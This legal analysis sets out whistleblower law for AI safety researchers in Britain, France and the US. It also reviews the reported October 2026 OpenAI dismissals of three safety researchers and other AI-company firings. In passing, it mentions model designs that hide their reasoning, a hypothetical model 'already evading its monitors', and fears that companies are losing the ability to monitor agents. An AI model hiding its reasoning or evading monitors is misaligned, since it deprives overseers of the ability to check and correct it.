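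A company can be liable for retaliation even if the manager who signs the dismissal doesn't know the real reason for it. In 2013, Kay Jhuti told her line manager at Royal Mail that she suspected colleagues of breaking the rules on customer incentives. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then built a false case that she was performing badly. Another manager believed it and dismissed her. In *Royal Mail Group v Jhuti* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the real reason for her dismissal was her allegation, which the line manager had hidden behind the false case.

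Compensation for a whistleblower has no upper limit, which matters to AI researchers with valuable shares. In 2023 a tribunal awarded Jhuti about £2.3 million. Tribunals can also order reinstatement but rarely do, and an employer can refuse and pay more money instead. Dismissed employees can apply within seven days for an order that continues their salary until the hearing, if they can show a good chance of winning. Managers can be personally liable, which might make a US executive more careful about ordering a dismissal in London.

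Jhuti received that award about nine years after she lost her job. Appeals made her case unusually long, but complicated claims often take more than a year to reach a full hearing, and by then the AI model an employee warned about may be obsolete.

### Recent reforms in Britain

The Employment Rights Act 2025 could help in several ways. It doubles the time limit for most tribunal claims to six months, though the government said this would begin no earlier than October 2026. It also cuts the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal to six months and removes the cap on compensation. The government planned both changes for January 2027. More whistleblowers could then make their employer prove the reason for a dismissal. Someone in Jasmine Wang's position, dismissed after accidentally opening an email, could also claim for her full losses without proving any link to a safety report.

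The act does little about whistleblowing itself. It confirms that workers can report sexual harassment, and its new limits on confidentiality agreements cover harassment and discrimination but not AI dangers. A private member's bill in 2025 proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower, and the charity Protect campaigns to require employers to investigate concerns. The government could help AI workers more quickly by adding the AI Security Institute to the list of prescribed persons, which it can do by order without a new act of Parliament.

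### The same warning from three offices

Suppose a US company has safety researchers in San Francisco, London and Paris, and each warns, as in the earlier example, that a released model sometimes recommends fatal doses of common medicines. Assume the company has broken no specific rule in any of the three places.

| Who receives the warning | San Francisco | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
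| The EU's AI Office | Not protected | Protected only under section 43G or 43H | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
| METR | Not protected | Protected only under section 43G or 43H | Probably not protected |
| A newspaper | Not protected | Protected only under section 43G or 43H, and harder to justify | Protected if the authorities fail to act, or the danger is imminent or manifest |

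French law protects the Paris researcher for telling her manager because it goes further than the Directive. Since 2016 France has protected people who report a threat or harm to the public interest, even if no rule was broken. In a country that adopted only the Directive's minimum protections, she would have to connect the doses to a breach of EU law, such as its product safety rules. France also treats a retaliatory dismissal as void, so she can ask a court for her job back.

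The company's London and Paris staff generally keep the mandatory protections of the country where they normally work, even if their contracts specify California law. Koivula and Koch add that someone outside the EU is covered if EU law governs her employment contract, but few companies would offer such a contract in San Francisco.

The San Francisco researcher can still use the AI Office's tool, which AIWI confirms is open to people outside Europe. But EU law wouldn't protect her against retaliation, and the AI Office isn't among SB 53's permitted recipients. AIWI notes that US securities law might protect her if she could also show that the company had misled investors, but she would have to report separately to the SEC. Otherwise she would depend on the company not finding out who she is. This seriously limits European law, since most frontier developers have most of their researchers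 in the United States.

Even the London and Paris researchers could have trouble if their shares come from the American parent company. If the parent cancelled the shares in retaliation, each researcher could claim their value as a loss from her local employer. Getting the shares back might be harder, because the parent isn't her employer and a US court may have to interpret the share agreement.

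## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy in the United States

An employee can make a report that a US statute protects, lose her job because of it, and still recover nothing because she can't prove why the company fired her or misses a filing deadline. Even if she wins, the award may not cover what she lost.

### The contributing-factor test

Companies rarely write down that they are firing someone for a warning. The employee usually has to prove it from circumstances, such as how soon the dismissal followed her report. Sarbanes-Oxley, the nuclear, aviation and contractor laws, California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 all make this easier by using the contributing-factor test:

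1. The employee shows that she made a protected report, and that someone involved in the decision knew or suspected it.
2. She shows that the company punished her, for instance by dismissing or demoting her.
3. She shows that the report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. It need not be the main one.
4. The company then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. "Clear and convincing" means roughly that this is highly probable.

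Suppose an AI developer fires an engineer three weeks after she told her manager that a colleague had falsified a containment test. Her last appraisal was excellent, and the manager has since complained in an email that she is "not a team player". This evidence is probably enough to reach step four. The company replies that she had missed four deadlines, so the court asks whether it would have fired her for that even if she had reported nothing. The company will probably lose if two colleagues missed as many deadlines and kept their jobs, but it will probably win if it had started the dismissal paperwork before she made her report.

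S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill in Congress, would use the same test. Dodd-Frank and New York's section 740 don't include it, so an employee who relies on either law may have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing.

### What counts as a contribution

Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS fired him about a month after the second conversation, although he had recently received a strong review. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a jury found for him. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

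In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer breaks the law if it treats an employee worse because of a protected report, even if it bears her no ill will. This matters at an AI company, where an executive may admire a researcher but fire her because her warnings seem too disruptive.

In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, which hears federal appeals from New York, threw out the verdict again by two votes to one. It objected that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority thought a report could affect a dismissal without helping to cause it, for example if it only led the company to ask its lawyers about the risk of being sued before firing the whistleblower. Murray's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) counted eight other federal appeals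 courts that had adopted the looser definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). Murray faced a second trial almost 14 years after losing his job.

The looser definition therefore still applies in much of the country, including California, but not in New York. The difference would matter most when a manager fails to defend someone. During their deliberations, Murray's jurors asked whether it was enough to have contributed "inactively, i.e. 'I'm not fighting for him.'" If a manager would normally have saved an engineer from layoffs but kept quiet because her report had embarrassed him, his silence made her dismissal more likely. His silence should count even under the Second Circuit's definition, though she would need evidence of why he kept quiet.

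The third step is easier for employees of federal contractors. They can show that a report contributed to the employer's action just by proving that the decision-maker knew of the report and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. The contractor laws borrow this rule from the statute for federal employees, which the Second Circuit contrasted with Sarbanes-Oxley.

### California's rule and the 90-day presumption

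In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court settled how courts should apply the test to section 1102.5. Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. Lawson refused and made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later put him on a performance plan and fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext.

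The California court unanimously held that the judge had used the wrong test. An employee doesn't have to disprove the company's explanation, because a company can have a real complaint about her work and also be punishing her for a report. Once she shows that the report contributed to the company's decision, the company has to prove that its complaint would have led to the same decision by itself. SB 53 contains almost the same wording, so courts will very probably read it the same way.

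Since 2024, California has also presumed retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts. The presumption, in section 98.6 of the Labor Code, covers reports protected by section 1102.5. Section 98.6 doesn't mention the separate chapter that SB 53 added to the code in 2025, so a safety researcher who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law probably can't use the presumption. It mainly helps at step three, when an employee has little evidence besides timing. An employer could avoid it by waiting until the 91st day, though an email discussing the delay would be strong evidence against the employer.

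### Where to file, and by when

Several federal laws require the employee to complain to an agency before going to court. The time limit for complaining starts when she is punished or, under some laws, when she learns of the punishment.

| Law | First step | Deadline | Access to a trial court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Labor Department | 180 days | If the department has made no final decision after 180 days |
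| Nuclear | Labor Department | 180 days | If there is no final decision after a year |
| Aviation | Labor Department | 90 days | None, only an appeal from the department's final decision |
| Federal contractors | The agency's inspector general | 3 years | If the agency denies relief or issues no order within 210 days |
| Dodd-Frank | Federal court | At least 3 years | Immediate |
| California section 1102.5 | State court | 3 years | Immediate |
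| SB 53 | State court | Probably 3 years | Immediate |

At the Labor Department, OSHA investigates first. If either side objects to its findings, an administrative law judge holds a hearing, and the loser can appeal to a review board and then to a federal appeals court. An employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim can leave this process after 180 days and have a jury decide her case. Under S. 1792, an employee would also start with the Labor Department and could go to court after 180 days.

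The short Sarbanes-Oxley deadline can pass while an employee is trying to settle privately. An engineer who negotiates with her former employer for seven months usually loses the federal claim, unless the company agreed in writing to extend the deadline or a judge excuses the delay. She would still have her claim under section 1102.5, but she may not be able to take it to court if she signed an arbitration agreement.

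### Arbitration

An employee who signs a pre-dispute arbitration agreement gives up her right to a court hearing without knowing what the dispute will be about. An arbitrator can award her the same money a judge could. For claims like these, California courts require a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence, and a written decision, and they require the employer to pay the costs particular to arbitration. But there is no jury, the hearing is usually private, and courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal errors.

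In 2019 California passed AB 51, which made it an offence to require workers, as a condition of employment, to arbitrate claims under the Labor Code or the state's discrimination law. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements on the same terms as other contracts. The legislature tried to avoid a conflict with that act by leaving signed agreements valid, so an employer could have committed a crime by obtaining a contract that a court would then enforce. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled two to one that the federal act displaced AB 51, because punishing employers for making arbitration agreements discriminates against arbitration even if the agreements remain valid.

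California would probably face the same obstacle if it added an arbitration ban to SB 53. Congress does not face it, because it can make exceptions to its own statutes. In 2010 it amended Sarbanes-Oxley so that no pre-dispute agreement can force an employee to arbitrate a retaliation claim under section 806. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company listed its shares. S. 1792 has a similar ban.

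Unless Congress clearly says otherwise, courts usually send even federal claims to arbitration. Erin Daly, who worked for Citigroup, sued under Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley. In 2019 the Second Circuit sent her Dodd-Frank claim to arbitration because Congress had not extended the ban on compulsory arbitration to that part of the act. Her Sarbanes-Oxley claim could have stayed in court, but the court dismissed it because she had not first taken it through the Labor Department. In 2020 another appeals court held that the civilian contractor law also allows compulsory arbitration, even though that law says employees cannot waive their rights.

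The Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an arbitration agreement doesn't bind a public authority that never signed it. California's Labor Commissioner could therefore still pursue an employer over retaliation if she chose to take the case. The company can also agree to go to court instead of arbitrating, as the model clause in an earlier section allows.

### What an employee can recover

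Sarbanes-Oxley entitles an employee who wins to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", including reinstatement, back pay with interest, and special damages such as legal fees. Several courts have also allowed compensation for distress. Murray's jury awarded him $903,300, of which $653,300 was back pay and $250,000 was for non-economic harm, according to the law firm Miller Nash. His legal fees and costs added almost $1.77 million, nearly twice the award. Few employees could afford to sue if losing employers did not have to pay such fees.

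Dodd-Frank doubles back pay but doesn't provide special damages other than legal costs. S. 1792 would offer both double back pay and compensatory damages. Under section 1102.5, an employee can recover ordinary damages and legal fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000. If the company dismissed her in violation of public policy, she can also seek damages for distress and, for especially malicious conduct, punitive damages.

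It is unclear whether SB 53 gives an employee damages. LawAI writes that a whistleblower who sued would be entitled to damages and an injunction. SB 53 provides for legal fees and temporary court orders against retaliation, but it doesn't mention damages. A developer could point out that the older chapter of the Labor Code, which contains section 1102.5, expressly preserves an injured employee's right to damages, and that the legislature left this out of the new chapter created by SB 53. LawAI's reading is better, because the Civil Code gives anyone harmed by an unlawful act a general right to compensation, and it would be odd to let a dismissed researcher recover her legal fees but not her lost salary. She should also bring a public policy claim, which would provide damages even if SB 53 does not.

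A temporary order could be worth more to an employee than damages. SB 53 lets her ask for one as soon as she sues, and the developer can't suspend it by appealing. A judge might order the developer to keep paying her or not to cancel her shares while the case continues. The judge might be more reluctant to order it to restore her access to unreleased models.

### One dismissal under five routes

Suppose an AI developer fires an engineer who earns $400,000 a year. She has $1.5 million in unvested shares, which would have vested in three equal parts over the next three years. After searching for work for exactly a year, she takes a job at the same salary. To compare only the remedies, assume that her report qualifies for protection under every law and that she proves retaliation.

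| Route | Salary | First year's shares ($500,000) | Later shares ($1 million) | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare policy, with a signed at-will clause | $0 | $0 | $0 | None |
| Model contract clause | $400,000 | $500,000 | Uncertain | Fixed payment of $400,000, and legal fees up to a limit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $400,000 | Probably $500,000 | Uncertain | Interest and legal fees; damages for distress uncertain |
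| Dodd-Frank | $800,000 | Uncertain: $0, $500,000 or $1 million | Uncertain | Interest and legal fees |
| SB 53 | Uncertain: $0 or $400,000 | Uncertain: $0 or $500,000 | Uncertain | Legal fees; a $10,000 penalty uncertain |

Excluding the later shares, interest and legal fees, she would get nothing under the bare policy, $1.3 million under the model clause and probably $900,000 under Sarbanes-Oxley. Under Dodd-Frank, she would get between $800,000 and $1.8 million, depending on whether a court counted the lost shares as back pay and doubled them. If she won under several laws, she could not be compensated twice for the same loss.

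The engineer's claim to the later shares is uncertain everywhere because she was an at-will employee, and the company could lawfully have dismissed her for some other reason before they vested. If a court ordered the company to take her back, the shares could continue to vest. Judges sometimes award future pay instead when the two sides can no longer work together, but the award might not include two more years of shares, especially if her new employer gives her equity. A private company's shares are also hard to value, and their price could have doubled or collapsed by the time of the trial.

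If the engineer had instead found an equally well-paid job after two months, her lost salary would be about $67,000, or $133,000 with Dodd-Frank's doubling. The fixed payment in the model clause would still be $400,000.

### How often employees win

Employees have rarely won Sarbanes-Oxley cases. In a 2007 study, Richard Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, examined more than 700 decisions from the statute's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA resolved and 6.5% of those that administrative law judges decided. In September 2008, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government had ruled for employees in 17 of 1,273 complaints since 2002.

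Both counts leave out settlements, which probably include many of the strongest claims. According to OSHA's annual statistics for the 2010s, across all the whistleblower laws it enforced, the agency formally found for the employee in only a few per cent of cases, while roughly a fifth settled. The statistics do not include how much employees received, and a company may settle a weak claim because a small payment costs less than a trial.

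Moberly found that most employees lost on legal grounds before anyone closely examined the employer's motive. Some worked for companies that the statute did not cover, while others had reported the wrong kind of misconduct or filed too late. Congress has since fixed some of these problems by covering subsidiaries and doubling the 90-day filing deadline, so employees may do better now than in Moberly's sample. But a generous contributing-factor test still won't help AI whistleblowers whose jobs or reports fall outside the statute.

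The process has also been slow. OSHA is supposed to investigate a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint within 60 days. In August 2020, the Labor Department's inspector general reported that OSHA's whistleblower investigations were taking 279 days on average, across all the laws it enforced. The delay can allow an employee to move her case to court, but she may need savings to live on until the case ends.

These figures provide little direct evidence about AI companies. SB 53's whistleblower sections have been in force for less than a year, and researchers at frontier developers can often afford better lawyers than most of the people Moberly studied.

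### OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Koch and his co-authors point out that two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that called for outside evaluation.

The dispute began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan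 Greenblatt on the app Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired the three about a week later.

OpenAI maintains that the employees it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a statement to NPR carried by KJZZ, it said they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it thinks they mishandled.

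The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. In their open letter, the three wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They had also warned internally about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control.

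By 23 November 2026, the press had reported no lawsuit or agency complaint by any of the three. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the California Attorney General's suit, filed a week earlier, as a case about cyberattacks and unsafe testing, so the suit would not compensate the three. They have until 30 March 2027 to file a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, if they have one, until October 2028 to file a public policy claim, and until October 2029 to file a claim under section 1102.5.

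### Whether the law covered the three researchers

All three worked on teams concerned with safety or with making models follow human intentions, so they were probably covered employees under SB 53. By August, Balesni had written a proposal that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning. According to Hindustan Times, he says he took it to a board member and a top executive. This is useful evidence because at least one of them probably had authority over him.

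The content of the proposal is a bigger problem. SB 53 protects reports of a specific and substantial danger, and OpenAI could argue that the proposal was a suggestion for industry policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a public post in which Balesni said the chance that AI kills everyone is above 10%. The post shows that his fear was sincere, but it doesn't identify a particular danger. He would have a better claim if he had told the executive that a named model was already evading its monitors.

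Section 1102.5 would help the researchers if they had warned that OpenAI was breaking its published safety framework. Sarbanes-Oxley seems unlikely to protect them, because OpenAI is private and nothing in the researchers' public statements suggests that they reported fraud against a listed customer's shareholders. The contractor laws might protect a concrete warning about a dangerous model if OpenAI held a suitable federal contract.

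Wang may also have a claim outside whistleblower law. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control or punish their workers' political activity, and the state's highest court has read this to include campaigning for a cause. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Wang signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. OpenAI fired her within 90 days, so she could invoke the presumption in section 98.6. But OpenAI has a strong reply. By Wang's own count, 1,385 other people signed the petition, and if many of them worked at OpenAI and kept their jobs, she probably wasn't fired for signing.

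### The conversations with METR

SB 53, section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley do not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. Korbak could argue that METR was acting for OpenAI, which had invited METR to investigate and made him METR's main technical contact. But METR had no authority over him and was not a fellow employee. Firing him for the reason he says OpenAI gave may therefore be lawful in California, even though it sounds like retaliation.

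OpenAI would still have to prove that its reason for firing Korbak was independent of any protected report. If its real complaint was that he had used an unapproved app, that reason would be independent. If he had told executives that they were losing the ability to monitor their agents, and OpenAI objected to his telling METR the same thing, a court could find that it had punished him for the warning rather than for how he delivered it. His remark that "talking to METR was my job", quoted in The Indian Express (2026), is also relevant here, because a jury may doubt that a company would fire someone for doing what it had assigned him.

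### Proof of the real reason

Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that the three researchers received different explanations. OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was his communication with METR, told Balesni that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. These differences alone prove little, since the three may have broken different rules. A change in the company's explanation for one person is more suspicious. Wang says accessing the email was the only reason OpenAI gave her, yet the spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI would need to explain what Wang did wrong after opening the email, or why it didn't tell her the full reason.

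The lack of a written explanation is also weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, because California doesn't generally require employers to give reasons for a dismissal, and lawyers often advise companies to say little. OpenAI spoke warmly of the three and said their departure left it "deeply sad", but this doesn't help the company much. After *Murray*, at least under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employer can be liable for retaliation even if it had no ill will toward the employee.

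The best evidence would come from how OpenAI treated other employees. The company questioned more employees than it fired. If one of the others had also exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt but had never criticised the company, and kept her job, the three would have powerful evidence of retaliation. If outspoken critics were investigated too and kept their jobs, that would support OpenAI. A court would also ask why investigators chose to examine these phones. If they picked known critics and ignored others with the same access to Astra's design, the researchers' warnings would count as having helped cause the dismissals, even under the Second Circuit's stricter definition.

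OpenAI could defeat all of this with one clear document, such as a message showing that Balesni had sent Greenblatt a secret design. That would probably persuade a court that the company would have fired him anyway. Balesni says he removed company secrets from the proposal and had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with Greenblatt. If OpenAI uses its internal investigation as a defence, it will probably have to show the researchers the findings, even if lawyers supervised the investigation.

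Twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI for some of the same information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October, asking him to say by 13 November what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter can't get anyone a job back, but a reply could help the researchers if OpenAI gave a reason it had not given them.

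On the public evidence, Korbak and Balesni can plausibly claim that their warnings contributed to the decision, but they would find it harder to show that those warnings were protected reports. Wang can point to the clearest inconsistency, but the public record contains less about what she reported internally.

### Other dismissals at AI companies

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. OpenAI could cite his firing as evidence that it punishes suspected leaks whoever is responsible, but he is a poor comparison because he had also criticised its security in a memo to the board and says this contributed to his dismissal.

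In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed plans to allow erotic conversations on ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that OpenAI had accused her of discriminating against a male colleague. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Even if she could prove that OpenAI dismissed her for opposing the plans, she might have no whistleblower claim in California unless she had warned that they would break a law. California also protects some warnings about catastrophic risks, but nothing about the plans suggests one.

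Two lawsuits against other companies fit the existing law better because both men alleged more than a danger that broke no law. Satrajit Chatterjee, an AI researcher, sued Google in a California court in 2022. He said it had fired him for challenging published claims about how well its AI could design computer chips, and for warning that Google might use those claims to mislead a potential customer. Google said it had dismissed him for cause. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a suspected fraud, but not those who only disagree about the science.

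Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in November 2025, saying the company had fired him days after his most detailed safety complaints. He had warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure AI said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. Gruendel says the company originally told him the reason was a change in business direction. If he can prove that, a jury could treat the changed explanation as evidence that neither reason was the real one. SB 53 was not yet in force and would not have covered a robot that injures one person, but California has long protected employees who complain about dangers in their own workplace.
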